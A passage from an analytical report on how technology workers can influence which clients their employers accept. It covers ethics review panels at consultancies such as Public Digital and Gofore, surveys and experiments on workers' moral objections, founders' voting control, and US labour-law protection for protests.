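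Public Digital, a technology consultancy that advises governments and companies, lets employees opt out of work they morally oppose. Thoughtworks, a much larger software consultancy, has reportedly offered an opt-out from military work. It is unclear whether Thoughtworks's managers can refuse a request, or whether opt-outs have ever left the company unable to staff a project. A consultant between projects who turns one down may worry about being the first to lose their job in the next layoffs, so the value of an opt-out depends partly on how much other work is available.

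### Public Digital's review meetings

In *How we make ethical decisions about the work we do*, Middleton describes a more formal procedure than Azavea's. She was then a partner at Public Digital and one of two chairs of its Ethics Review meetings. The firm screened potential new business for ethics and risk, and held a meeting when a decision was difficult. Every meeting included the colleague responsible for the potential contract, a staff member in a rotating seat, and the board's non-executive chair, who was there to challenge the others independently. Those attending also heard from anyone in the firm with lived experience of the client or its country.

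Any other colleague could come to watch or give an opinion. At least ten people typically attended, and sometimes more than twenty. The firm then told all its staff what it had decided and why. Employees could hear the case for a contract from the person who wanted it and reply directly before the firm committed, which few of the employees who protested at Google or Microsoft were able to do.

For a government client, the reviewers first considered how democratic the country was, using Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties and the World Justice Project's index of the rule of law. They also noted whether freedoms were growing or shrinking. Then they asked whether Public Digital could work there safely and effectively, and whether the project had a clear public purpose. Middleton found the last question the hardest and most subjective. For companies, the reviewers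 looked at how responsibly the client operated, including its environmental and social ratings and how these compared with others in its sector. They also considered the purpose of the work and the client's openness to new methods.

The first question is there because digital skills can help a government repress people as well as issue licences. A population register that speeds up benefit payments can also help an authoritarian state find its critics or shut out a minority. Public Digital would probably refuse an oil company in most circumstances, but would consider one whose new leaders wanted help to move to renewable energy.

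Public Digital set up the panel to decide the most complex cases, so it had more power than an advisory review. But a partner chaired it and the chair of the board sat on it, so the firm's leaders were making the decision in front of their staff. The published procedure includes no staff vote, no rule for cases where the rotating member disagrees with the rest, and nothing about whether the chief executive could reverse a decision, though that would be awkward after the chair of the board had taken part in it.

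Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, included employees in a review body with much less direct access to individual contracts. In 2018 more than 650 employees asked its chief executive, Marc Benioff, to reconsider the company's work for US Customs and Border Protection. Salesforce kept the contract and created an Office of Ethical and Humane Use, whose first head, Paula Goldman, started in January 2019. An advisory council of employees, executives and outside experts makes recommendations to the office.

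The best-known limit on customers' conduct that followed came in 2019, when Salesforce barred retailers from using its software to sell certain semi-automatic weapons to civilians. A rule like this covers thousands of customers at once, which suits a platform company better than meeting about each contract. But it did not settle the dispute that had led to the ethics office. In October 2025 The New York Times reported that Salesforce had offered ICE its AI to help it recruit thousands of new officers. In February 2026 employees again wrote to Benioff, asking him to denounce ICE and keep it from using the company's products. It is unclear whether the ethics office or the employees on its council had reviewed the offer to ICE, or whether anyone had to consult them.

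### What six refusals out of 17 can show

By 2022 Public Digital had held review meetings on 17 potential projects and decided against six of them, or 35%. The clients it turned down included several autocratic regimes, a company with a history of animal rights abuses, and an energy company focused on fossil fuels. Middleton wrote that some of the refusals meant giving up significant revenue. These refusals show that the panel did not simply approve whatever the sales staff brought in. No other firm discussed here has published comparable figures.

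The rate depends on which cases reached the panel, so it can't measure how strict the firm was overall. For example, two hypothetical firms might each receive 30 enquiries that raise a serious ethical concern.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiries that raise a serious concern | 30 | 30 |
| Turned down by sales staff before any review | 13 | 0 |
| Pursued without a review | 0 | 13 |
| Reviewed by the panel | 17 | 17 |
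| Refused by the panel | 6 | 6 |
| Panel's refusal rate | 35% | 35% |
| Turned down in total | 19 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

Both panels have the same record, but Firm A turns down about three times as many of the troubling enquiries. A panel can also raise its refusal rate by reviewing more cases that have no chance of approval, or lower it by reviewing harmless ones as a precaution. With only 17 cases, one different decision would move the rate by about six percentage points.

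The 11 projects that the panel didn't refuse are also hard to interpret. Public Digital may have carried them out as proposed, changed them to meet an objection, or lost them to a competitor. A changed project could be the best evidence that consultation works, but it wouldn't count as a refusal.

The figures also don't show how much difference the employees made. The partners may have wanted to refuse all six clients before they heard from anyone else. A firm could test this by having the chair write down a provisional decision before each meeting, then comparing it with the result. Over several years, that would give much better evidence of staff influence than the refusal rate, with almost no extra work.

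### Gofore's Ethics Desk and the United Arab Emirates

Gofore, a Finnish technology consultancy with nearly 1,900 employees, has an internal panel whose advice its managers are free to reject. The firm presents itself as a pioneer of ethical digitalisation in *We are building an ethical digital world*. In November 2021, it announced a project with the ethics specialist CoHumans, supported by a grant from the Finnish Work Environment Fund, to develop a way for technology workplaces to build ethical skills (Gofore, 2021). It established the Ethics Desk the following year.

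According to Gofore's *Annual Report 2025*, the desk is a working group of senior managers and experts from different roles, led by the head of sustainability. It assesses a potential project if it meets certain criteria or if any employee raises an ethical concern. Because any employee can prompt an assessment, a sales manager who wants a contract can't keep it from the desk just by deciding that it raises no difficulty. The desk then makes a recommendation, which managers consider alongside legal and business risks.

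On 8 January 2026 Finland's main daily newspaper, Helsingin Sanomat, reported on disagreements inside Gofore over possible work in the United Arab Emirates, drawing on leaked internal discussions and documents. Gofore (2026) responded the same day. It confirmed that it was considering, but had not yet decided, whether to take part in cooperation between the Finnish and Emirati governments on digital public services and AI, under an agreement linked to a meeting of the two countries' leaders in March 2025. It also said it would ask the police to assess the leak.

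The rest of the story is less certain. Some of it comes from *Gofore*, a thread on the investor forum Inderes where people who had read the newspaper article argued about it.

| Point | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Gofore was considering the work, and someone leaked an internal ethical assessment of it | Confirmed by Gofore |
| The Ethics Desk recommended "no-go" | A forum user's quotation from the newspaper article; Gofore's statement does not give the recommendation |
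| The desk and business managers agreed that they needed more information | A forum post written in the company's voice |
| About 20 employees criticised the project on an internal channel | The same post, describing what the journalist had found |
| Gofore bid for the project, joined it or dropped it | Unconfirmed |
| The police opened an investigation | Unconfirmed |

The post in the company's voice in the *Gofore* thread denied any conflict between management and the desk, mainly arguing that neither had considered business in the Emirates impossible. The desk could still have recommended against this particular project. Another user replied that the agreement to gather more information might have been the desk's second choice, after managers declined to follow its first. The two accounts could both be accurate, and only the full assessment and the messages around it would settle the matter.

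Gofore argued in its statement that it had helped build Finland's digital services for more than 15 years and wanted to help modernise other societies, which it could do only by working with their public authorities. Public Digital's first question leads to a more cautious view of the same kind of work. Freedom House rates the Emirates as not free, and a government that imprisons its critics could use better data systems against them. A supplier might build in safeguards that a less careful competitor would leave out, but it would need a way to keep the client from removing them later.

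The project's opponents had strong arguments from the company's documents. Gofore's *Our Human Rights Policy*, which the board approves, commits the firm to setting priorities by the severity and likelihood of potential harm, "not only business risks". The annual report, published after the leak, states that Gofore works only in countries comprehensively committed to international human rights. A contract with the Emirati government seems hard to reconcile with that statement as written. The report's account of important events in early 2026 covers an acquisition and a new share plan for managers, but not the Emirates.

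### How a recommendation can matter when leaders may reject it

A review can change a decision by giving leaders facts they lacked. A consultant who has lived in a country may know that its ministry for digital services shares data with the police. A developer may know that a feature the client calls optional is the only one that makes the product worth buying. This works when leaders already want to avoid the harm and have misjudged it. It won't change the mind of a chief executive who knows the facts and accepts the risk, as Matt Zeiler did at Clarifai.

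Employees who opposed a contract still benefit from knowing why the firm accepted it, because they can check later whether the reason held up. If a partner defends a project because the client has promised to publish the results, and the client publishes nothing, staff can raise that failure before the next contract. They can't do this if the leader says only that the company weighed the matter carefully.

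The time a review takes can also favour either side. While Gofore's managers were gathering more information, the company had not committed itself to anything and critics on the staff could keep arguing. But public tenders have deadlines. If a review begins a week before one, managers can say there is no time for further questions. Objectors may get what they want through delay alone if the review begins early enough.

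A written recommendation also makes it riskier to overrule the panel, since people outside management may learn of it. Before the Gofore leak, a manager who set aside a "no-go" would have had to explain the decision only to colleagues, but afterwards customers, job applicants and investors could ask about it too. Polaroid's promise not to supply the passbook system had a similar effect. The risk may still be small. According to one user of the forum, Gofore's shares closed 4% up on the day of the article.

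An employer that sees this danger may respond by writing less down. Gofore said that someone had "grossly misused and violated" its open internal dialogue, and it has good reason to protect information about a live tender. Competitors could exploit the information, and clients don't want to read a supplier's private opinion of their government in a newspaper. But employees who expect a police investigation, including those who would never leak anything, will be more careful about what they say on an internal channel. Managers may also share sensitive bids with fewer people. Both reactions would leave the Ethics Desk with less information, since it relies on employees to notice a project and raise a concern.

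The official alternatives to a leak were of little use to someone who opposed the project itself. Gofore's employees may contact the chief executive directly, and the company has an anonymous channel for reporting misconduct. The channel received two reports in 2025, neither within its scope. The team that handles the reports includes the chief executive, the chair of the board and a representative of the Ethics Desk. It can deal with misconduct such as bribery, but considering a lawful tender against the desk's advice breaks no rule. Microsoft's channel for staff concerns has the same gap.

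### When the company needs the money

Cheetham felt "incredibly fortunate" that Azavea could be selective and still grow. A company without enough work has to choose between keeping its principles and keeping its staff, and the employee who defends the principles may be the one who loses their job. Gofore had a hard year before the dispute. It cut 80 jobs in the first half of 2025, and its adjusted operating profit for the year fell from €23.9 million to €16.8 million. Without an acquisition, its sales would have grown little if at all. It also aimed to reach €500 million in sales by 2030, more than two and a half times the 2025 figure. This doesn't prove that money drove its interest in the Emirates, which lay outside the regions where it planned to expand. But managers under that pressure have more reason to ask a reviewer to reconsider a "no-go" than a recommendation to proceed.

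While business is good, a review panel can prepare for hard times, for example by requiring leaders who reject its advice to write down how much the contract is worth and what they would have decided at half the price. Leaders could still accept the work, but staff would know whether they did so because of a persuasive ethical argument or because the company needed the income. Staff could take that into account when judging the company's next promise.

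### After a sale or an acquisition

Gofore's assessments are part of its checks on bids, but a company can also gain clients by buying another firm. In September 2025 Gofore acquired Huld, a Finnish engineering company with 404 employees, for its expertise in defence and space. Huld's customers included Airbus, and Huld helped develop technology for Finland's purchase of F-35 fighter aircraft. Many of Gofore's employees may have welcomed the deal, given Finland's border with Russia, but it changed the kind of work the company does more than most single bids could. A panel that reviews only bids would have no part in deciding on an acquisition unless the board asked it.

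When a company with such guidelines is sold, its staff depend on the buyer to keep them. Element 84, another maker of mapping and satellite-data software, acquired Azavea in 2023. Cheetham's account of Azavea was still on Element 84's website in July 2026, but Element 84 could be leaving it online as company history while choosing projects by other rules. It is unconfirmed whether the ban on classified work, the case studies or the special weight given to the team survived the sale.

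Those guidelines also depended on the people who applied them. Cheetham wrote the principles and judged past decisions against them, and he or another executive usually had the last word on new ones. A buyer could adopt the guidelines unchanged and still reach different decisions with different executives. Thoughtworks has been through more changes of ownership. The private-equity firm Apax bought it from its founder in 2017, listed it on the stock exchange in 2021 and took it private again in 2024. An employee relying on the military opt-out would have needed each new set of owners and managers to honour it.

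## What surveys, interviews and experiments show about workers' objections

The cost of an opt-out to a company depends on how many employees object. Petitions and resignations reveal only the objectors who act, so researchers have to ask other employees what they think. In spring 2020 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, surveyed American AI professionals about working on projects funded by the Defense Department. The study, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), takes its title from two respondents' reasons for and against the work.

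The researchers used LinkedIn to find people with skills such as machine learning at companies in six American cities. They emailed about 4,000 of them, and 160 (4%) responded. Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, nearly 40% were neutral, and about 23% felt negative.

Those figures don't support the idea that AI professionals generally refuse military work, but the low response rate makes them uncertain. The share of people contacted who felt negative would be about 13% if objectors were twice as likely as everyone else to answer, and about 37% if they were half as likely. When the researchers left defence and security out of the invitation, about as many people replied. That suggests the topic did not put many people off, though Aiken and colleagues warn that the people who answered may still have differed from those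 who didn't.

### How the type of project changed the answers

In an experiment within the survey, the researchers described one of five invented Pentagon contracts to each respondent and asked how willing they would be to work on it. Two of the contracts used machine learning to predict extreme weather for disaster relief, either for the United States alone or with allies. Two others used it in augmented-reality headsets that would make soldiers more effective in battle, much like the Army contract that Microsoft employees had protested a year earlier. The fifth was for the Pentagon's back-office work.

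For disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on the American project and 81% on the one with allies. Only 42% were willing to work on headsets for American soldiers. That figure is imprecise because only 19 people saw that version, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 64%. The gap between relief work and battlefield work was still statistically significant. Willingness was also lower for back-office work than for disaster relief, perhaps because some respondents objected to helping the department with anything, or because they found office software dull.

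Respondents chose discomfort with how the Pentagon would use the technology more often than any other drawback on a list, including disagreement with the department's mission. Among those who already felt negative, 45% said that administrative or non-combat work would make them more willing. An employer with similar staff could reduce objections by changing the project, if it could also assure them that the customer would keep to the agreed use.

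Aiken and colleagues then asked what respondents would do if their employer bid for the contract. Across all five versions, 36% said they would express interest in joining the project, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid working on it. Avoiding the project was the most common response to the battlefield contracts. Some would raise concerns with a superior, but very few would protest publicly, resign or threaten to resign. An opt-out would therefore let most of these objectors do what they said they would do, and the company could still take the contract.

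Only 17% of respondents always knew who funded their projects. According to federal records, 63% worked for companies that had held a Pentagon contract since 2015. Forty-six percent said their input mattered to their company's funding decisions, while 35% disagreed.

These answers date from before the war in Gaza, the rise of commercial chatbots and Google's decision to drop its weapons exclusion, and opinion could have moved either way since then. The large neutral group matters most because a war or a scandal could turn many of its members into supporters or objectors. The answers are close to those in an older poll that Aiken and colleagues cite, run by BuzzFeed News in 2019, in which 59% of technology workers agreed that the industry should work with the government on military projects. BuzzFeed published little about the poll's method.

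### What British technology workers had seen and done

For *People, Power and Technology*, Miller and Coldicutt (2019) asked technology workers about past experience instead of an imaginary contract. The polling firm Ipsos MORI surveyed 1,010 workers online in February and March 2019 for Doteveryone, the British think tank where Miller and Coldicutt worked. The table compares all respondents with those who worked in AI.

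| | All technology workers | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen a decision they felt could harm people or society | 28% | 59% |
| Left a company over it, as a share of those who had seen one | 18% | 27% |
| Left a company over it, as a share of everyone | 5% | 16% |
| Satisfied with the outcome, as a share of those who reported a concern | 79% | 93% |
| Wanted more opportunities to assess the effects of their products | 63% | 81% |

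Of the 287 people who had seen such a decision, 51% raised it with colleagues, 47% told a manager or human resources, and 29% went to an outside body. Only 10% did nothing. These people were far more active than the CSET respondents expected to be, but they were describing decisions they already considered harmful, whereas many of the CSET respondents were considering a contract they liked.

The British workers mostly described problems such as poor testing, addictive features, weak security and job losses from automation, which may explain why 79% were satisfied when so many campaigns against military and immigration contracts failed. A manager can postpone a launch or fix a security flaw without giving up a customer. The 79% figure is therefore good evidence that reporting a problem can work, but weak evidence that an employee can stop a contract.

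The AI figures are harder to interpret. Among AI workers who reported a concern, 93% were satisfied with the outcome, yet 27% of those who had seen a harmful decision had left a company because of one. Some may have left without reporting anything, or had one concern resolved but resigned over another. The percentages for AI workers also come from a much smaller group than the full sample.

Some 78% of respondents wanted methods, workshops or other resources for considering the consequences of their work, and the same share wanted a single framework for governing innovation. They considered government regulation the most effective way to make companies take harm into account, and 45% thought the industry had too little of it. Only 2% thought a voluntary oath would work best. AI workers had more faith in company policies than in regulation. Miller and Coldicutt recommended clear company procedures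 for raising concerns and protection for conscientious objectors. They did not report asking whether staff wanted a vote on clients.

They also presented resignations as a business cost, using an estimate of £30,000 for each technology worker lost. The survey found 53 people who had left, which would have cost their employers about £1.6 million in total. But that loss was spread over many employers and several years, so no single executive had to weigh 53 resignations at once against a contract.

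### Why engineers with concerns often can't resolve them

In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues let software engineers define ethical concerns for themselves. They collected 115 survey responses in the summer of 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Military uses were the most common concern, raised by 17 people, followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). The researchers recruited volunteers through Twitter, programming forums and a developers' meeting, so these numbers don't show how common any concern is among engineers. The interviews are more useful for explaining what happens after someone objects.

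The outcome depended heavily on how big a change the engineer wanted. When one engineer noticed an error in safety software for cranes, the company investigated thoroughly because it also wanted the software to work. The same engineer objected to a feature that would wrongly deny some people flood insurance, and proposed a technical solution. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising his concern, since it would have amounted to asking the founders to close the business. Objections to a client are usually more like the payday lender case than the crane case, because correcting the code doesn't satisfy someone who thinks the client shouldn't have it.

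Money affected who could act. Engineers mentioned families to support, medical conditions and high prices as reasons to stay quiet. Having savings and no dependants made it easier to object, as did a life insurance payment that one person received after his father's death. An interviewee said that Indian engineers on H-1B visas who lose their jobs have so little time to find another that they take whatever is available. Others feared bad references.

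Seniority also helped workers leave projects they objected to. One respondent moved off a project easily and credited "My seniority and wide swathe of other projects to choose from". Similarly, among people in Doteveryone's survey who had seen a harmful decision, 26% of senior managers had left over it, compared with 18% overall. The senior managers may have had better savings and job prospects. Senior staff were also more than twice as likely as junior staff to have seen such a decision, perhaps because they attend the meetings where companies make them.

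A pleasant workplace could make objecting easier or harder. Some engineers found it easier to speak to managers they trusted, while others didn't want to upset a friendly boss. One said working remotely had made it easier to object, because he cared less about his manager's opinion. Consultants felt particular pressure to please clients who might bring more work.

Some engineers do seem to have stopped a project by leaving. One was the only person on his team with serious programming skills and thought the project could not have continued without him. A contractor heard that a client had cancelled a project after he resigned. But another person's employer hired a replacement, and he wondered whether he should have taken the work and done it badly. These outcomes fit the view that leverage depends on how hard someone is to replace, although the only accounts of them come from the people who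 left.

Widder and colleagues also disputed Belfield's picture of an organised AI community with a shared culture. None of their interviewees who worked on AI described themselves as part of such a community. Only one interviewee had tried to organise a union, and he had done it alone. The difference probably reflects where the workers were employed, since Belfield studied well-known campaigns, while only one of these 21 engineers was then at a big technology company. Most engineers work outside such companies, so it may be more typical for workers to object alone.

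### Persuading the product manager

Engineers often treat product managers, who decide what a team builds next, as the people they have to convince. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 American product managers and surveyed 303 people in related jobs in several countries about the responsible use of generative AI. The managers thought their job was to uphold standards set by their company's leaders, and did not see themselves as gatekeepers with the power to stop a product. Some assumed another team had already checked for ethical problems.

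In the survey, 77% said that it was unclear what responsibility meant in practice, and 37% said they lacked incentives to act on it. People who reported that their leaders were committed to responsible AI had roughly two to four times the odds of having adopted a given safeguard. The leaders may not have caused this difference, because people who already care about safeguards may pay more attention to what leaders say about them. The study didn't cover client selection, but if product managers approach customers in the same way, an engineer who persuades a product manager gains an ally who can apply the company's rules but can't turn down a contract.

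Reis (2026), in *Design Concept*, proposes an interactive story about technology and power to help technology workers think about the international effects of their work. Workers would make choices in the story, then discuss the results with colleagues at a workshop. The tool is only a proposal, so it provides no evidence about client selection. Reis assumes that reflection leads to more responsible technology, but acknowledges that some workers have little power to act and may suffer socially for raising such issues. Judging by Widder's interviews, lack of power seems to be a bigger obstacle than lack of reflection, because those engineers had already thought about the harm and mostly couldn't prevent it.

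### From protests to union activity

In *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) counted employees' public actions to compare two kinds of activism at technology companies. Social activism concerns the effects of a company's work on society, as in a protest against a military contract, while labour activism concerns matters such as pay and working conditions. They found that social activism made labour activism at the same company more likely six months to a year later. They argue that protesting together creates solidarity among colleagues, and that the resulting conflict with management gives them a reason to organise as workers.

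Google's history fits that timing, since employees walked out over sexual harassment seven months after the letter against Project Maven. A chief executive who rejects a demand about a client may therefore keep the contract but face a better organised workforce the next year. The study measured later activism but not whether companies dropped the clients.

A primary source for the study was the public archive of Collective Action in Tech, a volunteer group. According to its guide by Tan and Nedzhvetskaya (2020), the archive covers companies whose core business is information technology, but not neighbouring industries such as video games, and anyone can submit an action through a form. Jacobin's *Tech Workers at Every Level Can Organize to Build Power* (2021) reported that the group had documented more than 100 actions in 2020.

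An archive like this misses an engineer who quietly asks to change teams. It may also cover some companies better than others, because journalists and organisers watch a company more closely after a first protest and are more likely to record the next one. That could produce part of the pattern the researchers found. Some workforces may also be more outspoken about everything, though the delay of six months or more is harder to explain that way. Tan and Mazo both have experience as organisers and help to run Collective Action in Tech, so they know the campaigns well but are less independent.

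Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets It!*, asked current and former technology activists to assess the risks and effectiveness of possible actions, and found that their strategic thinking varied considerably.

### Do people demand more pay for work they think is wrong?

If workers dislike a job on moral grounds, an employer may have to pay more to fill it. Schneider, Brun and Weber tested this in two laboratory experiments (*Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, 2024) with participants from the joint subject pool of two Zurich universities. Groups of six competed for jobs over many rounds. In each round they stated the pay they wanted, and a computer hired those who asked for the least. Everyone in the group could see photographs of the people who had taken the work.

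An experiment compared the pay people demanded for two versions of a job, which was to advise a stranger choosing among ten options. Nine options paid the stranger one Swiss franc, then worth about a dollar, and added the cost of treating one child for malaria to a UNICEF donation. The tenth paid the stranger nothing and cut the donation by the same amount. Some participants had to recommend one of the nine. Others had to recommend the tenth and write that it would save the most children. Both versions took the same effort, so any difference in the pay they demanded came from the lie and the harm.

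Refusing the harmful job in that experiment could reduce the harm, because fewer strangers might receive bad advice. The researchers removed this reason for refusing in an experiment about guns. The harmful job was to select a false statement that played down gun deaths among American children, and to move donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, which opposes gun restrictions. Computerised workers filled any jobs that people turned down, so refusing could not prevent the harm. An engineer's refusal may also fail to prevent harm if another supplier takes the contract.

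Before each experiment, participants could lie about a die roll to earn more at other people's expense. The researchers used this to separate participants with stronger moral concerns from the rest. In the malaria experiment, almost none of those with stronger concerns ever lied about the roll.

| | Malaria experiment | Gun experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 240 | 354 |
| Could refusing reduce the harm? | Yes | No |
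| How often people with stronger moral concerns offered to do the harmful job | 62% | 79% |
| How often the others did | 91% | 97% |
| Average extra pay for the harmful job, compared with a neutral one | 2.58 francs | 0.53 francs |

The extra pay was large compared with the pay for neutral work, which was roughly 2.90 francs in the malaria experiment and about 0.50 francs in the gun experiment. The gap did not close, so people who refused saw others earn more round after round. One participant in the gun experiment gave up substantial earnings and left, knowing that this would not change the donations.

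Many people evidently refused because they did not want to do the harmful work themselves, even if someone else would, and not only to prevent harm. This supports letting individual workers opt out on grounds of conscience.

Refusing could also leave the work to less careful people. In the gun experiment, a hired worker could pay 0.20 francs to make the result slightly better. People with stronger moral concerns did so in 40% of cases and the others in 16%. Surprisingly, workers in the harmful job chose to pay to reduce the harm about 34% of the time, twice as often as those who could pay to do more good in a beneficial job. The researchers suggest that higher wages made this easier to afford, or that people wanted to make up for taking the job.

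### From Zurich students to engineers

Schneider and colleagues found a similar pattern in wages from 2010 to 2016. They asked people in Switzerland to rate how immoral various industries were. Wages were about 7% to 15% higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived immorality, after adjusting for factors such as workers' experience and managerial duties. The industries that people rated badly included weapons, tobacco and lending. Lenders may pay well for many other reasons, so the laboratory results are better evidence of cause, but the wage data suggest that the effect could matter outside a laboratory.

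The effect probably won't be the same size among engineers. The participants were choosing how to earn a few francs in an afternoon, with no career or visa at stake. They also largely agreed that the work was wrong. Only 12% of those in the gun experiment thought it ethical to move the donations to the rifle association, whereas 38% of the CSET respondents felt positive about Pentagon work.

That disagreement matters because an employer has to pay only enough to attract the most reluctant person it needs. Suppose a company has 100 engineers whose opinions match CSET's results, and a military contract needs 20 of them. About 38 would like the idea of working on it, so the company can staff the project without offering anything extra. But if it needs nine of its ten specialists in a rare skill, and two of the ten object, it has to persuade at least one objector.

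Even then, a company may find it cheap to pay more. If 50 engineers earning $300,000 each demanded 9% more, that would cost $1.35 million a year, which is little compared with a contract worth hundreds of millions. The company loses more if good applicants avoid it altogether. Schneider and colleagues cite a CNBC report that Facebook had trouble attracting top talent after the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users.

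### Stated objections and actual refusals

In the CSET survey, resigning was one of the least popular responses to a disputed contract, yet 18% of the British workers who had seen a harmful decision said they had left a company because of one. Both findings can be accurate, because the British workers could draw on their whole careers. They may also have had several reasons for leaving and remembered the most honourable one.

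The gap between opinion and public protest is wider. Nearly a quarter of the CSET respondents felt negative about Pentagon work, but fewer than one in twenty Google employees signed the letter against Maven. These are different groups, and some people who dislike military work in general may accept a particular contract. But the constraints Widder's interviewees described and the fear of reprisals at Google are good reasons to expect that many objectors don't sign. Counting signatures will therefore probably underestimate the number of objectors, but assuming that all objectors would resign will overestimate the company's likely losses by much more.

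People's stated principles still have some connection to what they do. Several days before the malaria experiment, participants rated how willing they would be to work for various Swiss companies and industries. Those who later lied for money had been more willing to work for companies and industries that other people considered immoral. But most participants with stronger moral concerns still offered to do the harmful job for pay at least once, and only about one in five refused it in every round.

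The laboratory subjects risked real money but not their jobs, and the CSET respondents were asked about a hypothetical contract, so neither study shows how often employees refuse real projects when their careers are at stake. Companies that let staff opt out of military work could fill part of this gap by publishing how many people were asked to join each project and how many declined. Those figures would still miss the objections of employees who didn't decline because they feared being laid off.

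## What law, unions and ownership can make binding on a founder

Employees would find it safer to refuse a project if they knew the company couldn't fire them for it. A law, a union agreement or the company's ownership rules could give them that assurance, and might also give them a say over clients that a founder couldn't take back. Each would have to limit the founder's legal power, which comes mostly from the votes attached to shares.

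### How ten votes a share add up

Many technology companies have two classes of voting shares. Investors buy Class A shares with one vote each, while the founders keep Class B shares with ten votes each. The table shows an invented company with 100 million shares.

| Holder | Shares | Votes per share | Votes | Share of company | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 10m | 10 | 100m | 10% | 52.6% |
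| Employees | 15m | 1 | 15m | 15% | 7.9% |
| Other investors | 75m | 1 | 75m | 75% | 39.5% |

The employees own more of the company than the founder does, but have less than a sixth as many votes. Even with every other investor on their side, the founder would outvote them by 100 million to 90 million. A founder who owns a fraction *f* of such a company, all in Class B shares, has a majority of the votes if 10*f* > 1 − *f*, which means owning more than one eleventh, or about 9.1%. If this founder sold a million shares and they converted to Class A, as usually happens on a sale, the founder would lose the majority, with 90 million votes against 91 million.

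Alphabet, Google's parent company, has this structure. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes in April, according to its proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they will vote on (Alphabet, 2026). Together they can outvote everyone else, but neither can alone. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had 227,560 votes out of about 14 billion.

Mark Zuckerberg alone controls 60.8% of the votes at Meta, Facebook's parent company (Meta, 2026), though he controls only about 13.5% of the shares. Palantir gave its three founders a special class of shares whose votes adjust as they sell other stock, so they can keep just under half of the total votes if they hold a minimum number of shares.

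### Why staff shares rarely help

Alphabet pays its employees partly in Class C shares, which have no votes. In 2026 it asked shareholders to let it add 200 million more to its stock plan, according to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* (2026), and they agreed. An engineer who receives these shares benefits if a Pentagon contract raises the share price, but can't use them to vote against the directors who allowed the contract.

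Meta's employees get voting shares, usually over four years. At the end of 2025 they were due about 115 million. If they had received them all at once, those shares would have carried 2% of the votes, and Zuckerberg would still have had nearly 60%. At the 2025 rate of about 62 million new staff shares a year, his share of the votes would take almost twenty years to fall below half, assuming he sold nothing and Meta bought back no shares. To outvote him even then, employees would need to have kept all those shares and to persuade practically every other investor to vote with them.

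Shareholders can propose abolishing the founders' extra votes, but the founders vote on that too. In 2026, outside investors in Meta proposed moving to one vote per share within about seven years. Management replied that the existing structure lets the company focus on the long term, according to Boardroom Alpha. Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* reported that the outside investors' proposals all failed. Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat them by himself.

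Employees who held a majority of shareholder votes still could not cancel a contract directly. Shareholders elect directors and vote on matters such as mergers, while the directors and the executives they appoint run the business. Most shareholder resolutions about company policy are only advisory. Employees would need to elect directors who shared their view, and those directors would need to find a chief executive willing to act on it.

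A chief executive without founder control can also ignore staff. Satya Nadella, who has no special shares at Microsoft, refused to cancel the Army headset contract when employees protested. Investors have little reason to press for his removal over a profitable contract unless the protest threatens the company's income. Founder control makes it harder for investors to discipline a chief executive, but employees lack that power with or without it.

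### When American law protects a protest

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied it to seven workers who had walked out of a freezing machine shop. The Act excludes supervisors, so a manager who signs a letter takes a greater legal risk than the engineers who sign it.

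The law protects a protest only if it concerns the employees' interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court read this requirement broadly and protected a union newsletter that discussed the minimum wage and state labour law, but it added that some causes are too remote from employees' interests to count. A letter asking for the right to refuse weapons work without punishment concerns working conditions, while one asking the company to drop ICE because of what the agency does to migrants is mainly about other people.

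Criticising the product can be riskier still. In 1949, technicians in a dispute with their employer, a North Carolina television station, handed out leaflets that called its programmes second-rate but didn't mention the dispute. The station fired them for disloyalty, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals in 1953. Polaroid made a similar accusation against Caroline Hunter in 1971.

Employees can improve their legal position by explaining how a contract affects their own work, for example by objecting to compulsory transfers, security clearances or punishment for raising safety concerns. How they protest also matters. The Supreme Court held in 1939 that workers who occupied a factory had lost the Act's protection, so people who sat in a Google executive's office in 2024 have a weaker case than colleagues who say they only stood nearby.

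### The cases over Google's dismissals

In December 2020 officials of the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the Act, issued a complaint accusing Google of unlawfully firing Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers in 2019. In 2021 they also took up the cases of Rebecca Rivers, Paul Duke and Sophie Waldman. Hearings before a judge began that August. The judge later ordered Google to hand over documents about Project Vivian, a company campaign against unionisation that one of its lawyers had described as an effort to convince employees that "unions suck".

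The case appears to have ended in a private settlement. No published ruling has decided whether Google was allowed to fire the five, so other employees have little guidance from it on searching internal documents or circulating a petition about a client.

Employees whom Google fired over the Project Nimbus protests filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board in spring 2024. They argued they had been protesting about their working conditions, while Google said they had disrupted the workplace. No decision on the charge is publicly known. The board lacked enough members to decide cases for most of 2025, after President Trump removed a member. If the employees win, they could get back their jobs and lost pay, but the board can't order Google to leave Project Nimbus.

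### What an American employer has to negotiate

A union that wins majority support can make an employer negotiate. The Alphabet Workers Union has not won that support across Google. It is a minority union, which Sum and colleagues define as one that workers join voluntarily but that cannot negotiate collective agreements. Few American technology workers belong to any union. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) quotes official figures that put membership at 3.7% among workers in computing and mathematical jobs.

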